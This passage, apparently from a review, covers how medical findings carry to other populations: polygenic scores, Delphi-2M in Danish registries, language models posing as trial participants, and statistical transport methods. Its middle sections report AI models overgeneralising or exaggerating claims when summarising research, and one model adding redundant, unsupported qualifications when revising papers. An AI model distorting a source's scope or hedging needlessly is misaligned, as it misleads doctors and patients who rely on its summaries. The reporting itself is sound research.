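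The assumptions fail for white blood cell counts. The Duffy null trait, which keeps some African Americans out of cancer trials, lowers the count of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The variant responsible is rare in white British people, and the training data didn't include it. African Americans therefore got higher-than-average scores, although their actual counts tend to be lower. The method also overstated its accuracy for them, because its uncertainty estimates can't account for a variant that isn't in the model.

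For most traits, the variants in a polygenic score usually don't cause the trait but tend to be inherited with ones that do. If one of these variants accompanies the causal variant in 90 percent of people in one population and 50 percent in another, it predicts the trait much less well in the second, even if the causal variant has the same effect in both. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, calculated that differences in how often variants occur together and in how common they are explain 70 to 80 percent of the loss of accuracy in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes.

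Sample size also matters. In *Genetic diversity fuels gene discovery for tobacco and alcohol use*, scores based on Europeans predicted better in every ancestry group than scores based on the group's own ancestry, probably because the European samples were much larger. This is an example of the benefit of sharing that the theory of bias amplification allows for. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, scores for taking up smoking lost accuracy with distance from their source population, whatever its ancestry, though the trend was much weaker for scores based on African ancestry.

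None of this shows that Europeans provided cleaner data. To test that, researchers would have to compare data sources of the same size and ancestry that differed only in how variable the participants were.

### When distance explains very little

Genetic distance predicts a polygenic score's accuracy for a group much better than its error for one person. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built scores for 15 traits from 336,923 people in the UK Biobank and measured the errors for 69,500 others. For height, genetic distance explained only 0.51 percent of the variation in squared error between individuals. A measure of neighbourhood deprivation explained more than genetic distance did for most traits, but no more than 0.53 percent for any trait.

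This is consistent with the correlation of −0.95, because Ding and colleagues calculated how uncertain the estimate of a person's genetic value should be, while Wang, Lin and colleagues compared the prediction with the person's measured trait, which also depends on diet, illness and luck. A doctor who used genetic distance to judge how wrong one patient's score is would be badly misled.

The pattern also varied by trait. Accuracy for height fell steadily with distance, but accuracy for white blood cell counts dropped almost to zero a short way from the source population. When the researchers re-estimated the variants' effects in the people closer to that population but outside it, 31.7 percent of the effects for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, had changed direction, compared with 9.6 percent for triglycerides, a blood fat that is about equally heritable. Some of these changes must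 be due to chance, but the contrast suggests a real difference, possibly because the genetics of immunity evolve quickly. The lymphocyte scores also spread out more with distance, so they became more extreme even though they predicted almost nothing.

Calibration can fail for reasons unrelated to the genetic score. *Performance of different polygenic risk scores for breast cancer risk prediction* (Tanha, Law and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of breast cancer within five years. It reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen woman who develops cancer has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

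| Ancestry, UK Biobank | Women tested | Cancers | AUC of a leading score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 212,360 | 3,083 | 0.64 (0.63–0.65) |
| South Asian | 4,435 | 43 | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |
| African | 4,427 | 27 | 0.57 (0.46–0.68) |

There were too few cancers in the smaller groups to establish whether the score works less well for them. The predicted risks were clearly too high in both groups, whereas the predicted number of cancers for European women was almost exactly right. But predictions based on age alone were also too high for the smaller groups. Tanha and colleagues had started from the average incidence for the whole British population, which is mostly white, and multiplied it by each woman's genetic relative risk. That average was wrong for the smaller groups, and using separate incidence rates would have corrected the error, while better genetic data would not.

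### Delphi-2M, from British volunteers to Danish registries

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model, Delphi-2M, on the medical histories of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. It works much like a language model, but it predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will occur instead of the next word, and it covers more than 1,000 diseases. UK Biobank participants are volunteers who are, on average, healthier, better educated and better off than other British people.

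The researchers then applied the model, unchanged, to the records of 1.93 million Danes. Danish registries cover the whole population, so they include people who would never volunteer for research. The average AUC was 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 for later diagnoses in the UK Biobank. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country were mostly easy to predict in the other.

The Danish result is encouraging, but an AUC measures only how well a model ranks people by risk. Halving Delphi-2M's predicted risk for every Dane would have left the AUC unchanged. In the UK Biobank, the predicted rates closely matched the number of cases in each five-year age bracket, but the participants were volunteers, and a good match among them doesn't guarantee one in a whole population.

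The small drop in AUC has several possible causes. The Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or alcohol, and the researchers had to convert older diagnoses from a different coding system. Diseases may also develop differently in Danes than in British volunteers. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show whether cleaner training data would have helped or hurt.

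The Danish test also leaves out the oldest patients, since it covered people who were 50 to 80 in 2016. UK Biobank, which supplied the training data, recruited most of its participants between the ages of 40 and 70 and has little data on anyone over 80, so Shmatko and colleagues warn that the model isn't reliable at those ages. Recruitment also skews the data at younger ages. People had to be alive to volunteer, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment and too few cases of diseases that kill quickly.

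Delphi-2M also learned patterns that came from how the records were assembled. Only some participants' histories included hospital records. For diseases that appear only in those records, the model predicted rates about ten times as high for people who already had a hospital record as for people who had none. Some of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker, but some of it reflects which records the UK Biobank obtained. The model's predictions could therefore be wrong in a country that keeps its records differently.

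One successful test abroad is weak evidence that a model will work in the next country. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studied six groups of surgical patients and found that calibration got worse as the patients and their outcomes differed more from those used to develop a model. A model can therefore pass a test at a hospital with similar patients and fail at one where the patients differ more.

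### Language models as trial participants

The cases so far concern predictions of what will happen to people. Predicting how a treatment will change those outcomes is harder, and a model can fail at it even when it predicts the outcomes themselves well. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) asked language models to play the participants in two trials that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The Swedish trial assigned 8,286 adults individually to reminders, nudges or a payment. The Ghanaian trial assigned whole villages to videos, some of which offered cash.

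The researchers tested models as released, after fine-tuning on eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys, and after fine-tuning on a pilot sample of 20 percent of the trial itself. They compared the results with 60 percent of the trial that the models had not been trained on. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with ranges across four models.

| Source of the estimate | Payment, Sweden | Low cash, Ghana | High cash, Ghana |
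|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants held out for testing | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Models fine-tuned on other studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Models fine-tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |
| The pilot itself, with no language model | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |

Models fine-tuned on other studies predicted vaccination rates near 30 percent, the average in those studies, even when the studies from the same country had very different rates. But their predictions also varied widely and erratically with the wording of each intervention. One model predicted that the Swedish payment would raise vaccination by 45 points, while another predicted that it would lower vaccination by 5.

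Fine-tuning on the pilot brought most predicted vaccination rates within the range of chance error. In Sweden, the models' probabilities for individuals were also well calibrated, and their squared errors were 15 to 17 percent smaller than those of a forecast that gave everyone the average rate for their group. The models still underestimated the effect of the payment, which is possible because the effect is small compared with the differences between people. Suppose 40 percent of people get vaccinated without a payment and 45 percent with one. A model that predicts 42 percent for the first group and 43 percent for the second is within 2 points of both rates, but it predicts an effect of 1 point instead of 5.

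The models had mostly copied the pilot, including its chance errors. In Ghana the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each video, and the models learned which of those villages had high vaccination rates. Village names explained 96 to 99 percent of the variation in their predictions, and little of what they had learned applied to other villages. In Sweden the models learned from four questions about attitudes to vaccines. What they learned there applied to new people, but an ordinary regression on the same questions predicted just as well. Across 72 comparisons with regressions fitted to the same data, the language models were more accurate once and less accurate 26 times.

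Two of the better results may be memorized. GPT-4o, which the researchers did not fine-tune, matched the published figure of 4.2 points for the payment's effect, but it could have been trained on the article. A forecast of no effect did about as well as the models fine-tuned on the pilot, and the trials are too small to show which was closer to the real effects.

In the Swedish trial, the failure was probably due to the pilot's small sample, since chance error in the pilot was about as large as the effects themselves. A difference between populations can't explain it, because the pilot and test samples came at random from the same trial. In Ghana, the effects of small samples are hard to separate from real differences between villages. Adding other trials didn't solve the problem, because each one, however large, provided evidence on the effects of only a few interventions in one population.

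## How language models report and apply trial findings

A doctor can give a language model the blood-pressure trial paper and ask for a summary, or describe the 85-year-old and ask what to prescribe. Researchers know much more about how models handle summaries, because they can compare a summary with the paper.

### When a summary is broader than its source

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made that comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. The summaries covered 200 abstracts, half of them from medical journals, and 100 full medical articles.

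They classed a text as generalised if any statement of its results was a generic (a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most"), was in the present tense, or recommended an action. They classed all other texts as restricted.

Suppose the blood-pressure paper concludes, "Among 2,000 otherwise healthy adults with a mean age of 55, the drug reduced the incidence of stroke from 4 to 2 percent." A model might shorten this to "The drug prevents strokes." The shorter sentence omits the numbers, the past tense and the description of the patients, so a reader could apply it to anyone.

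The categories depend on wording, though, and don't directly measure whether the patients have disappeared.

| Sentence in a summary | Category | Names the patients? |
|---|---|---|
| The drug halved the risk of stroke in healthy adults of about 55. | Restricted | Yes |
| The drug halved the risk of stroke. | Restricted | No |
| The drug halves the risk of stroke in healthy adults of about 55. | Generalised | Yes |
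| The drug prevents strokes. | Generalised | No |
| Doctors should offer the drug to people with high blood pressure. | Generalised | No |

"The drug halved the risk of stroke" would mislead the 85-year-old's doctor more than the present-tense sentence that names healthy adults of about 55, but the study counts only the present-tense sentence as generalised. Something similar happened with a real abstract about weight-loss surgery and cancer. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated", and the study counted this as a broader claim even though DeepSeek still named adults with obesity. The study's figures therefore can't show how often models drop the patient group.

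### How the models differed

Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries out of 100 contained one for each of three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
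| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the worst three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. That range counts only the general claims the models added, not those already in 20 of the abstracts. LLaMA 3.3 had the highest rate, adding a general claim to 73 of the 80 abstracts that had none, even though the prompt had asked it to avoid inaccuracies.

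Newer models mostly generalised more than older ones, but the developer also mattered. Claude 2 generalised in 19 of 100 summaries, about as often as the abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any Claude model and the originals, and they recommend Claude for summarising research. That seems generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalised in 40 summaries. It made 22 conclusions broader and 2 narrower, a split that would rarely occur by chance.

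The researchers also had expert summaries of the full articles from NEJM Journal Watch, which describes new research for practising doctors. These contained generalised conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95 percent interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison did not include Claude.

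The odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean that models generalised five times as often, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 55 percent of the experts' summaries generalised, their odds would be about 1.2 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 5.9 to 1, or 86 percent, so the models would generalise about one and a half times as often as the experts. A summary also counted as generalised if it contained a single broad sentence, which gave longer summaries more chances to be counted, and the analysis didn't adjust for length.

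Settings and prompts had large effects. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7, but many chatbots don't let users change the temperature. Asking for a summary without inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who think of something more when they try not to, but they didn't test this. The request also didn't mention scope, and a model can broaden a conclusion without introducing an obvious error.

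### Medical papers generalise too

Models learn to write about medicine partly from medical papers, which often generalise their results. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) reviewed 533 studies from four leading medical journals and found that 53.5 percent made at least one generalised claim. Almost none of these studies limited the claim to the countries studied, and only about a tenth gave a reason to expect the result to hold in other countries. Of the 335 articles that acknowledged limits to how widely their results applied, 52 percent still generalised.

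The rate ranged from 19 percent in *JAMA*, which tells authors to avoid overgeneralisation, to 84 percent in *The Lancet*, which asks them for a general interpretation of their results. Editors may therefore be able to reduce the problem, although the journals differ in other ways. Peters and colleagues recorded only the nationality of the people studied, so their review doesn't show how often authors ignored limits of age or illness. They also found generalisations in 55 percent of 143 Journal Watch summaries.

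Abstracts can also mislead through "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than the result justifies. According to *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), about 60 percent of a sample of trial abstracts with no significant main result contained spin. A model that summarised such an abstract faithfully would repeat it.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to overgeneralise from their training texts. Peters replies that many of the original texts did not make the general claims found in the summaries. He suspects that the people who rate answers during fine-tuning prefer ones that sound widely applicable. Both explanations could be right, and tests of finished models can't distinguish between them.

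### How people and models read an unquantified claim

"The drug prevents strokes" could mean that it does so in some patients, most of them or all of them. For *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic like the sentence about strokes, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The people and models rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people.

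Compared with laypeople, biomedical researchers rated the generics 0.48 points lower and psychologists 0.32 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. A researcher may therefore write a generic expecting readers to infer its limits, when many won't.

In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee proposed several remedies, including having models report results in the past tense. The past tense helped less than one might expect, lowering the ratings by 0.36 points overall. It had a smaller effect on laypeople than on psychologists and biomedical researchers, and a smaller effect still on the models. Changing "prevents" to "prevented" may do little for a lay reader if the sentence still doesn't mention the patients.

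The researchers also asked which wording would best report a positive result. About 6 percent of the people who chose a wording picked the generic one, compared with 52 percent of ChatGPT-5's answers and 4 percent of DeepSeek's. These preferences don't show how a model would use a claim when advising a patient. Some of the models' high ratings may have been reasonable, since DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings.

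### What a short summary can keep

Every summary leaves something out, and Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, develop a similar idea. They express the value of a summary of length *L* as

*V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) × *U*(*L*) / *C*(*L*),

where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *C* is the effort of reading, and *U* is whether the reader can safely act on the text. Shortening a summary raises its value at first by saving effort. At some length, however, it loses the conditions under which the finding holds, and *U* collapses. That length depends on the reader. Someone deciding which papers to read may need only the direction of a result, while someone writing a treatment guideline needs to know whom the trial enrolled.

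The formula is an illustration, not based on measurements. It helps explain how a one-line summary that is reasonable for sorting papers can cause harm when somebody saves it and later relies on it in a guideline. Spitale and Germani also concede that the alternative to a flawed summary is often reading nothing.

Saying who was in a trial can add very little length to a summary. "In healthy 55-year-olds, the drug halved the risk of stroke" has fewer words than "The drug is a safe and effective way to prevent strokes." But a trial may have 20 exclusion criteria, and a short summary can't list them all. The most useful ones to keep are those likely to change the treatment's effect, such as a limit on kidney function.

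The comparison with Journal Watch may also be unfair to the models, because experts write Journal Watch for doctors, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee didn't tell the models who their readers would be. Journalists and press officers may generalise more than these experts do, so the models may be no worse than many human writers. That doesn't make the models' summaries safer. Lay readers need the limits of a finding spelled out more than doctors do, since they read generics more broadly than biomedical researchers do.

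Spitale and Germani propose linking each claim to its source so that readers can recover the missing conditions. This works only if the source supports the claim. They cite a test of 14 models in which more than 94 percent of links were valid, but the sources supported only 39 to 77 percent of the statements that cited them.

### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. In the closest follow-up, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers as news. They measured changes in how certain the claims sounded, but didn't check whom the claims covered.

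| Model | Made more certain | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Exaggeration therefore persisted in some leading models, but no longer in all of them. For comparison, news stories by human writers raised or lowered the certainty of the same findings in 24 percent of cases. The stories were not written under the same conditions, so this is only a rough benchmark.

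The advice from 2025 only partly held in tests on five smaller models, where a temperature of 0 made the distortion worse. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of distorted news sentences from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining errors were about as likely to understate certainty as to overstate it. Telling a model exactly what to preserve may work better than asking it to be accurate.

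The newest GPT models can also be too cautious. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise paragraphs from computer-science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38 percent of the original claims and retracted another 8 percent. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost no unsupported qualifications. No model added them when asked only to polish the text. But when asked only for scientific accuracy, GPT-6 Astra still added about 80 percent as many qualifications as it had for peer review, the reverse of the effect that Peters and Chin-Yee found.

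Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. The retractions mostly corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. In medicine too, a qualification would have to be specific to be useful. "The trial excluded people with kidney disease" gives the 85-year-old's doctor a reason to look further, whereas "these results may not apply to everyone" is true of every trial.

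In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 trial summaries from three models on a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored lowest on avoiding unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, and the models tended to present results favourably. The scores are rough because they come from a single annotator.

The source texts may be changing as well. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging in abstracts fell by 31 percent at one large machine-learning conference and 21 percent at another after language models came into use. If hedging in medical writing also fell, even a faithful summary would contain fewer warnings.

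### Advice for patients outside the evidence

A model asked about the 85-year-old could point out that the trial enrolled nobody like her, hedge in general terms, decline to answer, or recommend the drug as though the trial had included people like her. Few researchers have measured how often models do each of these. The closest tests cover pregnancy and contraception, and they mostly measure whether the advice is safe and complete.

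In *The Role of Large Language Models in Hormonal Contraception Consultation*, three models recognised every major contraindication in ten cases, but with so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 72 percent. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* tested four models on pregnancy and breastfeeding in women with inflammatory rheumatic diseases. Rheumatologists rated all four similarly safe, but Gemini and Grok gave less complete answers than ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In an earlier study, *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5* (2025), Cornelison, Axon and colleagues checked the model's answers about taking 87 non-prescription medicines during pregnancy against a clinical reference work.

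Such tests measure whether models can identify recognised dangers. Models can learn contraindications because doctors write them down, often many times, but doctors write much less about what nobody has studied. Trial reports rarely mention frailty, as van Deudekom and colleagues found, so a model's training data may contain nothing about whether a drug's trials included frail people. The model would have to detect that this information is missing. A confident tone is no evidence that it has, because models' confidence often falls less than their accuracy on groups that are scarce in their training data.

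*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) comes closer to the question. It tested an instruction to check whether the evidence is sufficient before answering, and measured, among other outcomes, whether models recognised missing evidence and abstained when appropriate. As the title indicates, the gain in safety depended on who judged the answers, and some models became less helpful. However, its abstention test used cases that lacked the kind of information a doctor can often get by examining the patient, which is different from lacking trial evidence.

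Declining to answer whenever the evidence is indirect would be a poor general policy, because trials often leave out frail and pregnant people, and a model would therefore refuse them most often. A more useful reply would give the trial's result, state that the trial excluded patients like the 85-year-old, and explain why her kidneys and risk of falling matter. A test could score each of these elements separately.

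### Omitted or never learned

When a model summarises a paper and leaves out the patients' ages, it fails to report information that was in its prompt, regardless of what it learned in training. The findings of Peters and Chin-Yee are therefore not evidence that models learn more from clean trials, although the experiments with newspapers and novels suggest that models favour some kinds of source.

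When a model advises from memory, it may have left out the entry rules or never learned them.

Belem and colleagues asked models how much they agreed with each scientific claim. The answers had no meaningful correlation with whether the models made that claim sound more or less certain, which is some evidence that models don't exaggerate a claim because of what they have learned about it.

When a test combines summarising with giving advice, it is hard to tell which step caused an error. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of expert guidance on knee rehabilitation, then used the summaries to answer clinical questions. Its results can't show whether mistakes came from the summaries or from applying them, and its sample was too small to establish that models and experts did equally well.

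Researchers could separate these causes by asking a model for advice about the 85-year-old with and without the trial's paper in the prompt. When the paper is absent, they would also ask afterward whom the trial excluded. If the model can list the exclusions but leaves them out of its advice, a better prompt may be enough. If it can't list them, it needs the paper or different training data. To find out whether clean results make the omission more likely, researchers could train models on invented trials with the same entry rules but different amounts of scatter in their results.

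## Methods for carrying a result to another population, and how well they work

A trial's result can still be useful to a doctor whose patients are a different mix of the same kinds of people. Suppose a trial of the blood-pressure drug enrolled 1,000 people, 80 percent of them young and 20 percent old. The drug lowered blood pressure by 10 points in the young and 4 points in the old, an average of 8.8. At a clinic where 70 percent of the patients are old, a doctor should expect less. If the drug works in the clinic's young and old patients as it did in the trial's, the average will be

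0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the general rule, known as the transport formula. They use the example of a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to apply in New York, where people are older:

*P*_NY(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*_LA(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) × *P*_NY(*z*),

where the sum runs over every age *z*. The notation do(*x*) means that investigators assign treatment *x* instead of letting people choose it, and *y* is the outcome. The results for each age come from the Los Angeles trial and the number of people of each age from New York's records, so nobody has to run a trial in New York.

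Weighting the participants gives the same answer. Each young person in the blood-pressure trial gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each old person a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate now depends heavily on 200 people, which makes it less precise. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390.

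The weighted trial is about as informative as a trial of 390 people with the clinic's mix of ages. If only 20 of the 1,000 participants had been old, each would have a weight of 35, and the effective sample size would be about 41.

### What the formula assumes

Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list the conditions under which such an estimate is correct. A well-run randomised trial normally meets the conditions about treatment, such as every participant having some chance of receiving each treatment. The conditions about who takes part are harder to meet. People with the same measured characteristics must have the same average outcomes inside and outside the trial, so in practice the investigators must have measured every relevant effect modifier. Dahabreh and colleagues call this assumption "strong and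 untestable". The trial and the target population must also overlap.

Deciding what to adjust for takes knowledge of causes as well as data. Suppose the drug's effect depends on frailty, which nobody recorded, but both datasets show who uses a walking stick. In the trial's city a fifth of people are frail, and only they use sticks. In a second city 70 percent of people use one. If they do so because they are frail, adjusting for stick use correctly lowers the estimate from 8.8 to 5.8. But the records would look the same if only a fifth of people there were frail and the health service gave sticks to anyone who asked. The right answer would then still be 8.8, so the adjustment would introduce an error.

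Pearl and Bareinboim make this argument with language skills as a stand-in for age. They propose drawing a diagram of causes and marking each variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. The diagram then determines which formula is right, or shows that none exists. For example, a characteristic that the drug changes, such as potassium level after a month of treatment, needs a different formula from the one used for age.

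Researchers must also decide whether to carry over an effect as a ratio or as a difference. For 100 patients like the 85-year-old, carrying over the drug's effect on strokes as a ratio predicts ten strokes prevented, while a difference predicts two. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) argues that the two assumptions are largely incompatible. *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026) cites 2024 research by Murad and colleagues, who found that effects expressed as ratios often fail to carry over between populations with different starting risks. It is therefore also an assumption that the blood-pressure drug halves the risk of stroke at every age.

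### When a group is missing altogether

Now suppose the trial excluded old people. Their weight would be 0.7 divided by zero, so weighting can't produce an estimate for the clinic. The trial shows an effect of 10 points in the young and provides no direct evidence about the old.

A doctor could still set limits. If the effect in old people might be anything from −5 (a rise in blood pressure) to 10, the clinic's average lies between

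0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−5) = −0.5 and 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10.

Enrolling another 10,000 young people wouldn't narrow this range. Only data from old people or an extra assumption would. For instance, if we assume the drug doesn't raise old people's blood pressure on average, the range becomes 3 to 10. Reweighting can therefore correct for a group's underrepresentation only if the trial includes some of its members.

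Some exclusions do no harm. Dahabreh and colleagues explain that a trial that recruited in only a few places can inform decisions elsewhere if location is unrelated to the outcome once other characteristics are known. But if every characteristic in the entry rules matters, the result extends only to people who could have entered. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a set of principles backed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, calls for a qualitative assessment of feasibility as well as formal calculations. That assessment is a good time to look for missing groups, because software may return an estimate without warning that any are missing.

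Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, show what researchers can do when overlap fails. They started from START, a trial in which 74 percent of patients on methadone completed treatment for opioid addiction, compared with 46 percent on buprenorphine. The target was 166,270 Americans receiving such treatment. Lu and Basu divided them into three groups:

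| Group | People | Methadone's estimated advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Well represented in the trial | 149,712 (90%) | 24.9 points |
| Scarce in the trial | 13,487 (8%) | 22.5 points, by extrapolation |
| Excluded, because pregnant or under 18 | 3,071 (2%) | 38.7 points, by extrapolation |

They then asked how wrong the extrapolations could be before the overall conclusion changed. Even if the effect in the scarce and excluded groups were −4 times the 24.9-point effect in the well-represented group, the average completion rate across the population would still be about 12 points higher on methadone. An effect of −4 times is almost −100 points, which is close to the worst case possible, because nearly everyone in those groups would have to complete treatment on buprenorphine and nearly nobody on methadone.

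This makes the average very secure, but only because the groups with doubtful estimates are small. It provides almost no information about pregnant patients, who make up 97 percent of the excluded group. Their figure comes from a model of patients who weren't pregnant. For the under-18s, Lu and Basu extrapolated from participants aged 18 to 20. The analysis included 16 people in that age range, only two of whom were on methadone.

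The same thing would happen at a clinic where only 2 percent of the patients were old. If the effect in the old were between −5 and 10, the clinic's average would be between 9.7 and 10, but the 85-year-old's doctor would still have to consider the full range from −5 to 10.

### Outcome models, weights and both together

When researchers adjust for more than age, most combinations of characteristics will occur in few participants or none, so they use a statistical model instead of averaging the results for each group. An outcome model predicts each person's result from their characteristics. Researchers fit it to the trial's participants and average its predictions over the target population. A participation model estimates each person's probability *p* of being in the trial. Researchers then weight each participant in proportion to (1 − *p*)/*p*, so that participants who resemble the people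 outside the trial count for more.

A doubly robust method uses both models. It starts with the outcome model's average prediction for the target and adds the weighted average of the model's errors in the trial. Suppose a poor outcome model ignores age and predicts an effect of 8.8 for everyone. In the trial it is 1.2 too low for the young and 4.8 too high for the old. With the correct weights, the correction is

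0.3 × 1.2 − 0.7 × 4.8 = −3.0,

which brings the estimate to 5.8. If instead the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average zero at each age, so the bad weights do no damage. The estimate is correct in large samples as long as either model is.

Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. The table shows the results when about 200 of 2,000 people had joined a trial. The true effect in those who had not joined was about 0.9.

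| Method | Average error | Standard deviation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result, unadjusted | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| Outcome model | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Weighting | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Doubly robust | 0.00 | 0.39 |

Weighting removed nearly all the bias, but its estimates varied so much that they were typically further from the truth than the unadjusted trial result. With 1,000 participants out of 10,000, weighting did better than no adjustment but was still much less precise than the other methods. The outcome model did best partly because its form was correct in the simulation, which researchers can't count on in practice. Dahabreh and colleagues warn that when the outcome model is wrong and the weights vary greatly, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than one from the outcome model alone.

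They also applied the methods to a trial of heart surgery that had kept records on eligible patients who declined to take part. In the trial, surgery lowered ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points (95 percent interval from a fall of 8.7 to a rise of 2.7). The adjusted estimates of this reduction for the patients who declined were all between 1.3 and 1.9 points, with similarly wide intervals. That agreement is a weak test of the methods because the two groups of patients were similar.

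Double robustness doesn't help when the trial is missing a group. If the trial enrolled only young people, an outcome model could predict 10 for everyone and have an average error of zero there. The correction would be zero and the estimate for the clinic would be 10, when the right answer might be 5.8. In this respect, an outcome model is riskier than weighting, which fails visibly when the trial has no members of a group.

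In practice, most researchers use weighting. Manke-Reimers and colleagues found 20 studies, published up to December 2024, that applied these methods to a practical question. Twelve used weighting and five used a doubly robust method. Only seven discussed overlap, and 12 described no specific approach to choosing the characteristics they adjusted for.

### How wrong an assumption would have to be

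No analysis of the trial can confirm that it measured every effect modifier, but researchers can calculate how much a hidden one would matter. Suppose old people outside the trial get δ points less benefit than the old people in it, perhaps because they are frailer. The clinic's average is then

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (4 − δ) = 5.8 − 0.7δ.

It reaches zero when δ is about 8.3, which would mean that the drug raised blood pressure by 4.3 points in old people outside the trial. A doctor who finds that implausible can be fairly confident that the drug has some average benefit, though not of its size.

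*Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) generalises this idea to differences that vary from person to person. Such methods are useful only if somebody can judge which values are plausible, which is hard for a quantity nobody has measured. Andridge, Song and West (2025), in *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model*, make this easier by using two parameters that each have a fixed minimum and maximum, so researchers can try the whole range. Their method also needs only summary data about the target population, which helps when a registry won't release individual records.

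Of the 20 applied studies that Manke-Reimers and colleagues found, 12 reported a sensitivity analysis. Many of these varied the statistical model or the treatment of missing data, which doesn't test for a hidden effect modifier.

### Comparing transported estimates with real results

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations*, reviewed 15 papers that carried trial results over to ordinary patients. In one of the best known, Cole and Stuart reweighted ACTG 320, a trial of a combination of HIV drugs, to match the age, sex and race of Americans with HIV. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets.

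| Trial and outcome | In the trial | Estimate for ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| ACTG 320, HIV drugs: hazard ratio for AIDS or death | 0.51 (0.33 to 0.77) | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) |
| COMET, two heart-failure drugs: odds ratio for death | 0.83 (0.74 to 0.93) | 0.62 (0.39 to 0.99) |
| DAPT, longer anti-clotting treatment: change in clots in stents, in points | −1.01 (−1.41 to −0.54) | −0.40 (−0.99 to 0.15) |
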